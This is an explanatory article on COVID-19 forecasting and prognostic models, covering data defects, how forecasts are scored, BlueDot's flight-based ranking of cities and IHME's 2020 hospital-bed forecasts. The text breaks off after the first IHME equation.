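# Artificial intelligence for COVID-19: forecasting the spread and planning hospital beds

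## What the models predicted, from what data, and how predictions are scored

From the first weeks of 2020, research groups, companies and public agencies built computer models to predict where and how fast SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, would spread. They also built models to estimate how ill each patient would become, so that hospitals could plan and assign their beds. Much of this work was called artificial intelligence. Some of it used machine learning, in which a program fits its own rules to examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. But several of the best-known models were conventional statistical or epidemiological models with little or no machine learning.

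### A curve for a place, a risk for a patient

An epidemic curve is the count of new cases, hospital admissions or deaths plotted by day or week. A model of spread extends that curve into the future for a county, a state or a country. A forecast predicts what will be reported, and its horizon is how far ahead it looks, usually one to four weeks. A scenario projects what would happen under stated assumptions, such as school closures or the spread of a new variant, and often runs for months. Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022) note in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* that a forecast is not conditional on such assumptions, so anyone can check it against the numbers later reported. If a scenario's assumptions don't come true, a mismatch with those numbers doesn't show that the scenario was wrong. The dataset comes from a public collection of forecasts that the University of Massachusetts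 Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up in April 2020.

Hospitals use forecasts for decisions that depend on the total number of patients. CDC's *Behind the Model*, an explainer on short-term forecasting, lists decisions about buying equipment and consumables, scheduling elective procedures and adding staff for a surge. A manager who expects 40 COVID-19 admissions next week instead of 25 can postpone hip replacements and call in agency nurses without knowing who the 40 patients will be.

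A prognostic model estimates a patient's risk of a later outcome, such as death or intensive care, from inputs like age, oxygen level and blood tests. Doctors can use the estimate to decide whom to admit and whom to send home, how often a nurse should check a patient, and who gets an intensive care bed when there are few. Many of these models predict deterioration, meaning that a patient gets worse and needs intensive care or mechanical ventilation, or dies. Some studies count only death or ventilation, and some set a limit of 24 hours while others use a month, so two models of "deterioration" may not predict the same event. Prognostic models can also help forecast bed demand, because the risks of individual patients add up to an expected number of beds.

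### The data and their defects

Forecasters first had reported cases to work with, which include an infected person only if that person takes a test and the result reaches the authorities. Case counts therefore depend on the supply of tests as well as the number of infections, and a county that doubles its testing can report more cases while infections fall. Counts also vary by day of the week, and *Nowcast-It*, which presents a toolbox for correcting reporting delays, notes that very few cases are reported on Saturdays and Sundays. The forecasts built on these counts performed so poorly that CDC stopped publishing them on 22 December 2021, citing their low reliability.

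Death counts depend less on who gets tested than case counts do. But they lag behind infections, because weeks can pass between infection and death, and reporting the death takes more time. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) cites a CDC analysis in which authorities received reports of 63% of COVID-19 deaths within ten days. The raw US death counts that Johns Hopkins University compiled also jumped from day to day, partly because some authorities released a backlog all at once.

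US hospitals had to report each day's new COVID-19 admissions to the federal government, and these figures were much more complete than the case counts throughout the pandemic, according to the same work. CDC says it now forecasts admissions partly because they are more common than deaths, which makes them easier to model, and partly because hospitals can respond to a surge. But mandatory reporting lapsed between late April and the start of November 2024. In mid-October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) listed 31 states, including California, Texas and Florida, where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week. Emergency department visits give an earlier signal, since admissions tend to lag them by one to two weeks. CDC added forecasts of these visits to its public page in February 2026, though hospitals report them voluntarily.

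Wastewater can reveal infections that testing misses, because infected people shed the virus into sewers whether or not they take a test, but figures based on it can differ widely. *National COVID-19 trends, November 24* (Ladyzhets, 2026) compared two national figures for nearly the same week in November 2026. The concentration of virus rose by 11% in the WastewaterSCAN network's data and by 1% in CDC's. A week or so earlier, the epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers had found that wastewater levels were moving from moderate to high in three of four US regions while emergency visits and hospital admissions stayed flat. In *Outbreak Outlook*, Rivers (2026) decided to keep "watching and waiting". In *Dr. Ruth Report, 11/8/26*, the physician Ruth Ann Crystal (2026) compared two modellers who both use wastewater, one of whom estimated 230,000 new US infections a day and the other 1,136,000. She leaned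 towards the lower figure because that modeller also used emergency visits. The nearly fivefold gap suggests that wastewater is a better guide to whether infections are rising or falling than to how many there are, though the difference between 11% and 1% is reason for caution about the direction too.

Two other sources record movement. Air-passenger counts give the number of travellers on each route. Forecasters combine these counts with a guess at the share of travellers who are infected to estimate how many infections a city will import. That guess is unreliable early in an outbreak, when the city of origin has tested hardly anyone. Passenger counts from an earlier year also stop reflecting actual travel once airlines cancel flights, and they leave out road and rail. Phone mobility data come from devices whose owners share their location. Companies aggregate the data into measures such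 as trips between counties or time spent at home. The data cover some groups of people better than others, and they can show that two people were in the same shop but not whether they wore masks or stood near each other.

Prognostic models draw on electronic patient records, which hold vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and treatments. Hospitals keep these records primarily for care and billing, and only secondarily for research. Gaps in the records are rarely random, because doctors order blood tests for patients who look ill, so having a result at all is a sign of severity. Treatment also changes the outcomes used to fit the models. If intensive care saves a patient who would otherwise have died, the patient is recorded as a survivor, and a model fitted to such records may rate the next similar patient as low-risk. Testing and treatment practices also differ between hospitals, and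 they changed quickly during 2020.

### Reporting delay and data revision

In nearly all of these sources, the latest numbers are incomplete when they first appear, and the authorities correct them later. This problem, called data revision, matters more to forecasting than any of the sources' other defects.

Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, distinguish the reference date, to which a number belongs, from the report date, on which it became available. Suppose a health department has received reports of 300 cases for last Monday by Wednesday, 420 by Friday and 500 by the end of the month. These counts have the same reference date but different report dates. Case counts normally rise as late reports arrive, which epidemiologists call backfill. Percentages can rise or fall, because their numerators and denominators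 are updated at different speeds. Tang and colleagues found that insurance claims data for the reference date of 1 August 2021 took more than 180 days to settle in most US states. Reinhart and colleagues (2021), in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, stored both dates with every observation so that researchers could recover what anyone had known on a given day.

Hospital admissions figures can change substantially after they are first reported. In its *Release Notes & Frequently Asked Questions*, CDC warns users to be careful with the most recent two weeks of data. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured revisions for the 2024/25 season by state-week, meaning one US state or territory in one week. Later revisions changed the last available admissions figure by more than 10% in 40% of state-weeks, and by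 more than 25% in 18% of them.

The newest points on the curve are usually too low, so an epidemic that is still growing can look as if it has peaked. In Australia, cases seemed to decline between 25 and 30 June 2020, and the forecast of 8 July predicted a continued decline, with an unusually narrow range. According to *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response*, the forecast was lower than every later daily count, and even lower than the counts for days that had already passed when the team issued it. The team had corrected its data for reporting delay, but not by enough.

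Reporting delays also shorten the warning an indicator gives. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* explains that an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of hospital admissions, but takes a week to reach the surveillance system, gives one week's notice.

Prospective evaluation means scoring predictions made before the outcome was known. Retrospective evaluation means scoring a model on past data, and researchers who use the corrected figures give their model information that no forecaster had at the time. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, for example, deliberately and openly used finalised data throughout to compare models in an idealised setting. Comparing such a result with forecasts that other teams made in real time from the faulty numbers can mislead. The US Forecast Hub time-stamps each submission for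 this reason.

### Equations, trends and learned patterns

Epidemiologists had a standard tool long before 2020. A compartmental model divides a population of $N$ people into groups and moves them from one to the next by means of equations. In the SEIR version the groups are the susceptible ($S$), the exposed ($E$), who carry the virus but cannot pass it on yet, the infectious ($I$) and the removed ($R$), who have recovered or died:

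$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \sigma E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The average time in the exposed group is $1/\sigma$ days and in the infectious group $1/\gamma$ days. The reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, follows from them:

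$$\mathcal{R}_t = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S}{N}$$

The reproduction number is the average number of people each infectious person infects. If an infectious person infects 0.5 people a day for five days, it starts at 2.5, and it falls to 1 once 60% of the population is no longer susceptible. The epidemic grows while the number is above 1 and shrinks once it is below 1. After six rounds of transmission, or about a month if each round takes five days, a thousand new infections become about 3,000 at a reproduction number of 1.2 and about 530 at 0.9. Health agencies still publish estimates of whether infections are growing. Ladyzhets reports that CDC's forecasting centre rated them as growing or likely growing in 34 states on 18 November 2026.

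These equations predict infections, which nobody counts directly. To forecast reported cases or hospital admissions, the modeller also needs the share of infected people who get tested or go to hospital, and the delay before they do. The outputs of the forecasting model in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) include a reproduction number, daily infections, reported cases and hospital admissions. The strength of this kind of model is that it can represent changes in behaviour. For example, if people stay at home, the modeller lowers $\beta$. Its weakness is that the modeller has to supply a value of $\beta$ for next week, which depends on what people and governments will do.

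Statistical time-series models extend the pattern of past counts without modeling transmission. In the simplest case, they predict next week's count as a weighted sum of the counts of recent weeks. They need little data and little theory, and they work as long as the near future resembles the recent past. The even simpler baseline model is a naive forecast that the latest reported value will continue. The Forecast Hub's version puts a range around that value, based on how much the count changed from week to week in the past. Other models are compared against this baseline, which is not easy to outperform when counts are changing little.

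Machine-learning models also work from past data, but they can take in many inputs at once (mobility, weather, search queries, neighbouring counties) and fit relationships that no one specified beforehand. This flexibility means they need many examples, and in March 2020 most places had only a few weeks of data from one epidemic. Many teams combined different types of model. Some kept the compartments and used machine learning to set the rates. Physics-informed neural networks are trained to fit the data and obey the epidemic equations at the same time. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) compares them with compartment-style models.

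Prognostic models vary in the same way. Some are simple scores that can be added up on paper from a handful of items, with weights from an ordinary regression. Others are machine-learning programs that use dozens of entries from the patient record.

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models into one. CDC takes the median of the submitted forecasts, which limits the effect of any single extreme forecast. Over the pandemic years, the Hub's ensemble forecast of deaths was the most accurate overall. However, taking the median doesn't correct errors that all the models share, such as those that arise when every team uses the same incomplete admissions figures.

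### Scoring a forecast

A single-number forecast can be scored by its absolute error, the distance between that number and the outcome. Hospitals also need to know the plausible worst case, so forecasters give prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Over many forecasts, 95% intervals should contain the outcome about 95% of the time; if they contain it only 70% of the time, the forecaster was overconfident. Good coverage alone doesn't make intervals useful, because an interval from zero to a million admissions will always contain the outcome but won't help a hospital plan.

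Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the measure that most of the field now uses. It starts from the interval score, which combines width and misses. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with a stated probability of $1-\alpha$, and an outcome $y$:

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The first term is the width. The other two are zero if the outcome lies inside the interval, and otherwise they grow with the distance by which it lies outside. For a 95% interval $\alpha$ is 0.05, so each admission beyond the edge costs 40 points. The weighted interval score (WIS) averages this over $K$ intervals and adds the error of the median $m$:

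$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better. Forecast Hub teams submit 23 quantiles for admissions and deaths, which make a median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. For a forecast with no intervals, the WIS is the absolute error of the median. The score has the same unit as the data, here admissions. It is also "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect to score best by stating what they really believe.

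CDC's ensemble forecast for the week ending 24 October 2026 gave a median of 3,600 new US hospital admissions and a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800. The latest reported figure was 3,800, for the week ending 10 October, which CDC described as the number "so far reported". This example scores only the median and that one interval, so $K$ is 1. If 4,000 people were admitted, the median would be off by 400, and half of that is 200. The interval is 3,300 wide and contains the outcome, so the interval score would be 3,300, which multiplied by 0.025 is 82.5. Adding 200 and 82.5 gives 282.5, and dividing by 1.5 gives a WIS of about 188.

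Now suppose the number is 7,000. The median is off by 3,400, which contributes 1,700. The outcome is 1,200 above the upper limit, so the interval score is 3,300 plus 40 times 1,200, or 51,300. This contributes 1,282.5. The WIS is about 1,988.

A more cautious forecaster with the same median might have given an interval of 1,500 to 8,000. That forecast would score about 242 if there were 4,000 admissions and about 1,242 if there were 7,000. The wider interval scores slightly worse in an ordinary week but much better in a bad one, so which approach scores better over a season depends on how often bad weeks come.

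The WIS is measured in admissions, so large states and epidemic peaks dominate any average of it, and a raw score of 188 can't be interpreted without knowing how many patients were admitted. Researchers therefore often divide a model's mean WIS by that of a reference model on the same targets. A ratio below 1 means that the model did better than the reference. The result depends on the reference. *EpiFlow* (2026), on forecasting from wastewater, used a standard time-series model as its baseline, whereas the Hub uses a naive one.

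Choosing a score also involves a value judgement. Bracher and colleagues imagine two forecasts of hospital beds, one centred on about 60 and the other, slightly narrower, on about 80. The actual number turns out to be 190. The logarithmic score, an older measure that depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, rates the forecast of 60 better, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The WIS rates the forecast of 80 better, at 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better), according to the team's *Correction* (2022). They favour the WIS here because a hospital that prepared for the pessimistic end of the forecast of 80 would have had 128 beds ready instead of 118, although both are far too few. They concede that the stricter logarithmic score may be the better choice where a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm.

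### Scoring a prognostic model

A prediction for a single patient is a risk, which is compared with whether the event happened rather than with a curve. The most widely reported measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not. If 100 of 1,000 hospital patients deteriorate, there are 90,000 possible pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not. If the model gave the patient who deteriorated the higher risk in 72,000 of those pairs, its AUROC is 0.8. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

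The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If every predicted risk were halved, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, although the risks would be badly off. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 should deteriorate. Calibration matters little to a doctor who only wants to see the sickest patient first, but a planner who adds up the risks of a whole hospital needs it, because doubled risks would lead to a plan with twice as many beds as needed. Calibration is also easily lost over time. When treatment improves and fewer patients die, a model fitted to the first wave will overstate the risk in the second, even if it still ranks patients correctly.

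In daily use, a hospital usually sets a threshold, and the model flags every patient who scores above it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag. If both are 80% in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model flags 80 of the 100 who deteriorate and misses 20. It also flags 180 of the 900 who do not deteriorate. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, is therefore 80 out of 260, or 31%. Staff who respond to every flag will find about two false alarms for each true one.

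A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the patients who deteriorate. The right threshold depends on what a flag leads to, since false alarms are more acceptable when a flag prompts an extra check by a nurse than when it assigns the last intensive care bed.

The same model can perform much worse in another hospital. If sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% but only 20 of the 1,000 patients deteriorate, the model flags 16 of them and 196 who do not, and its positive predictive value falls to under 8%. In practice sensitivity and specificity also change, because a model fits the patients it was built on better than it fits new ones. The most important test is therefore external validation, in which researchers try the model on patients from places or times not used to build it.

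## BlueDot: using flight data to predict which cities the virus would reach

In the first days of January 2020, nobody outside China had a record of daily cases from which to project the epidemic's growth, so forecasters worked on the simpler problem of where infected travellers from Wuhan would land. Much of the press attention went to BlueDot, a Toronto company founded by the physician Kamran Khan. News reports credited its artificial intelligence with spotting the outbreak before the World Health Organization (WHO) and then predicting which cities the virus would reach. These were separate tasks. For the first, software scanned the news and passed a report to human analysts. For the second, researchers ranked cities by the number of air passengers arriving from Wuhan.

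### The alert of 31 December 2019

BlueDot's software scanned more than 100,000 articles a day in 65 languages for news of over 150 diseases. It used natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, which can translate articles and tell anthrax the disease from Anthrax the heavy metal band (Pressman, 2020, *How A.I. is aiding the coronavirus fight*). At about 10 a.m. Toronto time on 31 December, the software flagged an article in Chinese about 27 cases of "pneumonia of unknown cause", according to CTV News' *How a Canadian company spotted the coronavirus outbreak before health officials*. BlueDot's experts, who review a handful of the software's finds, took this one seriously, and the company warned its clients the same day.

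Wuhan's health authorities announced a cluster of 27 cases that day, so the article very probably reported their announcement. If so, the software had quickly found a public statement rather than inferred a hidden outbreak from scattered clues.

At least two other services were faster than BlueDot. HealthMap, an automated news scanner at Boston Children's Hospital, sent out an alert at 11:12 p.m. Boston time on 30 December, almost eleven hours before BlueDot's software flagged its article. AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?* reports that HealthMap rated the alert only 3 out of 5 for seriousness, and that HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise its importance. ProMED, a volunteer-led network of experts who share outbreak reports, sent a more detailed alert about half an hour after HealthMap's. Its deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, had started work four hours before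 HealthMap's alert, after a contact emailed her a Chinese social media post about a Wuhan health agency's notice. BlueDot and WHO both feed ProMED's reports into their own systems, which therefore depend partly on human experts.

Valentin, Mercier and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases*, report that ProMED picked up the outbreak first, on 30 December, followed by HealthMap on 31 December. The two accounts may differ only because of time zones, since it was already 31 December in Europe when HealthMap's alert went out. Valentin and colleagues also found that PADI-web, a French scanner built for animal diseases, picked up three articles on the 31st, after the official notice was out.

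WHO's timeline (2020) shows that it also learned of the cluster on 31 December, when its China office picked up the Wuhan notice and its news-scanning platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), picked up a report on ProMED. WHO tweeted about the cluster on 4 January and issued its first detailed public report on 5 January. BlueDot's clients therefore heard about the cluster four or five days before WHO told the public.

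Later papers overstate this lead. *Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2025) puts it at about a week, and *From fragmented to integrated surveillance in LMICs* (2026) at nine days. Nine days after the alert, on 9 January, WHO made a different announcement, that Chinese authorities had identified a new coronavirus.

### The 20 cities

The ranking appeared in *Pneumonia of unknown aetiology in Wuhan, China*, a short paper that Bogoch, Watts and colleagues (2020) submitted to the *Journal of Travel Medicine* on 8 January. Four of the six authors worked at BlueDot and a fifth had consulted for it. The team used ticketing data from the International Air Transport Association (IATA) for January to March 2018 to count the passengers whose trips began in Wuhan. The data cover about 90% of commercial flight itineraries, and IATA estimates the rest by modelling.

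The count includes people who changed planes. Melbourne, for example, had no direct passengers from Wuhan but received 5,648 through other airports. The table lists the 20 busiest destinations, grouped by country or territory, with each city's rank before its name.

| Country or territory | Cities and passengers from Wuhan, January to March 2018 | Vulnerability index |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1 Bangkok 41,080; 5 Phuket 16,656; 16 Krabi 5,718; 18 Surat Thani 5,624; 19 Chiang Mai 5,293 | 0.711 |
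| Hong Kong | 2 Hong Kong 23,707 | 0.664 (China's score) |
| Japan | 3 Tokyo 20,001; 15 Osaka 5,745 | 0.926 |
| Taiwan | 4 Taipei 17,645; 14 Kaohsiung 6,617 | 0.710 |
| South Korea | 6 Seoul 13,727 | 0.879 |
| Singapore | 7 Singapore 13,123 | 0.878 |
| Malaysia | 8 Kota Kinabalu 12,661; 13 Kuala Lumpur 6,822; 20 Penang 5,059 | 0.761 |
| Macau | 9 Macau 10,932 | 0.664 (China's score) |
| Indonesia | 10 Denpasar (Bali) 9,065 | 0.563 |
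| Australia | 11 Sydney 8,431; 17 Melbourne 5,648 | 0.913 |
| United Arab Emirates | 12 Dubai 7,389 | 0.765 |

The last column is the Infectious Disease Vulnerability Index, which runs from 0 to 1. Despite its name, a higher score means that a country is better able to cope with an outbreak. The index combines measures of demography, health care, public health, disease dynamics, domestic politics, international politics and the economy. Bogoch and colleagues listed it beside the passenger counts but did not combine the two. They found it somewhat reassuring that most of the places that received many travellers from Wuhan had high scores.

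The researchers couldn't turn these counts into expected infections because nobody knew what share of Wuhan's travellers carried the virus. That share affects the expected number of cases but not the ranking, as long as it is the same for every destination. If one traveller in 10,000 was infected, about four infected travellers would be expected to reach Bangkok over the three months, compared with about 41 if one in 1,000 was infected. The paper gives no dates or case numbers.

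### The ranking against the first exported cases

Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China on 13 January and Japan the second on 15 January, according to WHO. Shi, Tanaka and colleagues (2020), in *Travel restrictions and SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, date South Korea's first case to 20 January, Singapore's to 23 January and Nepal's to 24 January. The United States reported its first case on 21 January, and France reported three cases on 24 January. Kuo and Chiu (2021), in *Airline transportation and arrival time of international disease spread*, date Vietnam's first case to 23 January. A follow-up paper by Bogoch, Watts and colleagues (2020), *Potential for global spread of a novel coronavirus from China*, records that Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau also had cases by 23 January.

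That makes eleven countries and territories by 24 January, and seven of them had a city on the list. The other four were the United States, Vietnam, Nepal and France. Australia and the United Arab Emirates, which also had cities on the list, reported cases on 25 and 29 January.

The ranking roughly matched the order in which these places confirmed their first cases. Thailand, home to top-ranked Bangkok, was first, and Japan, home to third-ranked Tokyo, was second. Hong Kong ranked second but confirmed its first case after South Korea, whose capital ranked sixth. Even a ranking based on perfect passenger counts would often be wrong, because where the first infected traveller flies is partly chance. If every traveller was equally likely to carry the virus, the chance that it reached Bangkok before Hong Kong was 41,080 out of 64,787, or 63%.

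Bali is harder to judge. Shi and colleagues list no case in Indonesia by 26 February, but their list also wrongly shows none for France or the United Arab Emirates. A country without a confirmed case may have had no infected arrivals or may have failed to detect them. Indonesia had the lowest vulnerability score of any country on the list, so a failure of detection is plausible. The same uncertainty affects every comparison with first cases, because they are dated by when a laboratory confirmed the infection, not by when the infected person landed.

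The journal published the paper on 14 January, the day after Thailand's announcement, but had accepted it on 10 January, so the prediction came before the outcome. Metabiota, a competitor in San Francisco, has a weaker claim. Its director of data science told Pressman that the four countries with the highest importation risk on 14 January were the first four to receive cases, but Thailand had reported its case the day before.

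These hits are weak evidence that AI predicted the spread, because ranking the cities required a passenger count and no machine learning. Quartz, the news site, wrote that BlueDot had correctly predicted Bangkok, Seoul, Taipei and Tokyo, which ranked first, sixth, fourth and third in a list of 20. All four are among the main destinations for flights from China generally. In their follow-up paper, Bogoch and colleagues counted passengers from Wuhan and nine other Chinese cities, including Hong Kong, and found that the five busiest destinations were Taipei, Bangkok, Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore. Someone with no data on Wuhan could therefore have named most of the hits.

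Kraemer (2020), who co-wrote the study, was more modest about it than the press. *Air travel could spread Wuhan pneumonia to further international locations* quotes him calling it a useful way of stratifying risk, for example to decide where to send laboratory tests first. That is a fair description. A list of likely first arrivals is a weak guide to where an epidemic will take hold. Large outbreaks broke out in Italy, Iran and South Korea in the second half of February, and neither Italy nor Iran had a city among the 20.

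### What a fuller model adds

To estimate dates and numbers, a modeller has to simulate the epidemic at the origin as well as the flights out of it. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) did this in *The effect of travel restrictions* with a metapopulation model, which links many separate populations by travel. The model has more than 3,200 populations, each centred on a transport hub, usually an airport, in about 200 countries and territories. Within each population, people pass through the stages of an SEIR model. Every simulated day, some of them also travel, and an infected traveller can start an outbreak at the destination. The numbers of travellers come from airline records and data on ground travel. Each step is partly random, so the team ran many simulations and reported the median and range. This is a conventional epidemiological model and uses no machine learning.

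The team simulated an epidemic that began with 40 infections from animals between 15 November and 1 December 2019. They then looked for reproduction numbers that produced about as many exported cases as other countries had found, allowing for missed cases. The best estimate was 2.57, with infections doubling every 4.2 days. From this they estimated that Wuhan had had about 118,000 infections by 22 January (90% interval 62,000 to 200,000), which they could not have done from passenger counts alone.

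China closed Wuhan to travel on 23 January. Chinazzi and colleagues ran the model with and without the ban and found that it delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only about three days. Travellers had already carried the virus to other cities, where it could spread without new arrivals from Wuhan.

The effect abroad was larger but temporary. About 86% of exported cases had come from Wuhan, and the ban reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by 77% in early February. In the simulations, exported cases rose again over the following weeks, with Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen as the main sources. Cutting 90% of travel to and from mainland China would still have left 35 detected exported cases a day by 1 March if the virus had kept spreading at the same rate. If transmission had also fallen by a quarter, there would have been five a day. The scenario with unchanged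 transmission did not occur.

The model also helps explain one of BlueDot's misses, the absence of any American city from its top 20. Before the ban, the model put the United States' share of the risk of receiving an exported case at 4.7%, compared with 22.8% for Thailand and 7.4% for South Korea. American cities probably missed the top 20 because visitors to the United States spread out over several airports, and a ranking of cities understates the risk to such a country.

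Chinazzi and colleagues compared the projected infections in each Chinese province with the cases reported by 1 February and found a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The reported numbers were far lower. The team concluded that China was detecting about one infection in four, but a model that overestimated infections would produce the same gap. The comparison therefore supports the model's estimates of how infections were distributed across provinces more than its estimate of the total. Nobody can check the three-day delay directly, because there are no data on how the virus would have spread without the ban.

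### Effective distance

Simulating 3,200 populations takes a great deal of data. For the narrower question of when a virus will arrive, a much simpler measure may be enough, as *Epidemic Arrival Times; Theory, Discussion, and Limitations* (2020) suggests. Brockmann and Helbing proposed it in 2013 and called it effective distance. Two places are close if a large share of the travellers leaving one go to the other, however many kilometres lie between them. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of travellers leaving place $i$ who go to place $j$, the effective distance of that leg is

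$$d_{ij} = 1 - \ln P_{ij}$$

A destination that receives half of the travellers is at a distance of 1.7, and one that receives 1% is at 5.6. The distances of a journey's legs are added together, and the effective distance between two places is the total for the shortest route. Suppose 0.1% of A's travellers fly directly to C, which gives a distance of 7.9. If 10% of A's travellers go to a hub and 10% of the hub's travellers go on to C, each leg has a distance of 3.3, and the route through the hub is shorter at 6.6.

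In Kuo and Chiu's example, 399 of the 71,980 flights from Málaga in a year's schedule went to Bucharest, which puts Bucharest at an effective distance of 6.2 from Málaga. Tokyo's two airports are only about 71 kilometres apart but have no regular flights between them, so by this measure they are almost infinitely far apart.

The arrival time is then the effective distance from the origin, $D$, divided by an effective speed, $v$:

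$$T = \frac{D}{v}$$

*Saving Human Lives* (2014) explains that effective distance depends only on the travel network, while the speed depends on how the disease spreads. A modeller can therefore work out the order of arrival from travel data alone but needs to know something about the disease to predict dates. For destinations with direct flights, the order normally matches a ranking by passenger numbers. Unlike BlueDot's method, effective distance also covers places that the virus reaches through outbreaks elsewhere.

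Effective distance has a decent but far from exact record for COVID-19. Using 2017 flight schedules and the dates of first cases in 178 countries, Kuo and Chiu found that it predicted arrival better than distance in kilometres. The fit was poor within China. *A Linear Regression Prediction Model of Infectious Disease Spread* (2022) compared Chinese cities' distance from Wuhan with the dates of their first reported cases. Distance accounted for 36% of the variation in dates, or 44% without the cities of Hubei, the province around Wuhan. Late reporting was part of the problem, as some cities in Hubei were closer to Wuhan by this measure than Shanghai was but reported their first patient much later.

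Pandey, Zhong and Rennert (2025), in *Mobility-informed metapopulation models predict the spatio-temporal spread of respiratory epidemics across scales*, tested predictions of the order in which COVID-19 reached US states, measuring from Washington state, which had the first reported infection. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For influenza in 2024–25, measured from Texas, it was 0.48. The COVID-19 test assumes a single starting point, although travellers from abroad could also have brought the virus directly to other states.

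Shi and colleagues used effective distance to estimate how much airline restrictions had reduced the risk of importing the virus, and found a median change close to zero. This result supports Chinazzi and colleagues' finding that travel restrictions alone achieved little, but only weakly, because the list of first cases contains errors.

### Later tests of early-warning systems

Systems that scan news for outbreaks have become more common since 2020, but Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues (2026) note in *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* that few studies have comprehensively assessed how well they work. In earlier evaluations, the systems ranged from one day behind official reports to 20 days ahead. These figures can overstate how well a system works, because official reports are often late and a very early alert may concern a different illness.

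Shen and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, the time between a virus's arrival in a country and the first detectable rise in reported cases. An alert is useful if it comes within that window, which for the Omicron variant had a median length of 28 days across 117 countries. None of the alerts about Wuhan was early relative to the start of the outbreak. The first patient later identified there fell ill on 1 December 2019, about a month before HealthMap, ProMED or BlueDot detected the outbreak.

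*Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (2022) tested HealthMap and EIOS on influenza in 24 countries. The two systems detected 22 of 238 outbreaks (9.2%) within two weeks of the start. Both scan news reports, and the start of an ordinary flu season gets little coverage, so the result may understate how well they would detect a new disease.

South Korea's experience is more encouraging. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, report that the country's disease control agency used EIOS to screen 99,945 articles from June to October 2023 and identified 425 events. The agency learned of eight of these before WHO officially listed them, by 20 days on average. That lead is useful, but the agency screened about 12,500 articles for each event it found early.

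People still do much of the judging. Boston University describes BEACON, a newer alert system in which a large language model and HealthMap support human experts. BlueDot now uses AI to write its routine reports and has 30 clients in 24 countries, according to University of Toronto Magazine's *A Sentinel for Global Health*. Because its alerts go to those clients, outsiders can't easily count how many were false alarms, which makes it hard to judge how much its success on 31 December 2019 shows about its reliability.

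## The IHME forecasts of hospital beds in spring 2020

By late March 2020 the virus was spreading across the United States, and hospitals needed to know how many beds to prepare, and by when. On 26 March the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts of deaths and of the hospital beds, intensive care (ICU) beds and ventilators each state would need over the next four months. It revised the forecasts every few days on a public website.

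IHME first built the model for the university's own hospitals, UW Medicine. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a paper by IHME's forecasting team, says the projections led UW Medicine to add capacity quickly, partly by suspending non-urgent surgery and rearranging wards. National use followed within days. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, note that the model came up at a White House press briefing on 31 March and call it very influential in federal decisions about ICU resources. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* describes the model's later use in deciding when to lift restrictions.

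The model was AI only in a loose sense. It used curve fitting, a kind of regression. IHME's statisticians chose the shape of the curve, and a program adjusted three numbers for each place until the curve matched the deaths reported so far. IHME did thank Microsoft's AI for Health programme in its press releases, but for hosting IHME's charts in the cloud.

### A bell curve for every state

IHME worked from deaths because case counts depended on scarce tests. It did not simulate infection. Instead it assumed that cumulative deaths per head in every place would follow the same S-shaped curve, the Gaussian error function:

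$$D(t) = \frac{p}{2}\Big[1+\operatorname{erf}\big(\alpha(t-\beta)\big)\Big], \qquad \operatorname{erf}(x)=\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^x e^{-u^2}\,du$$

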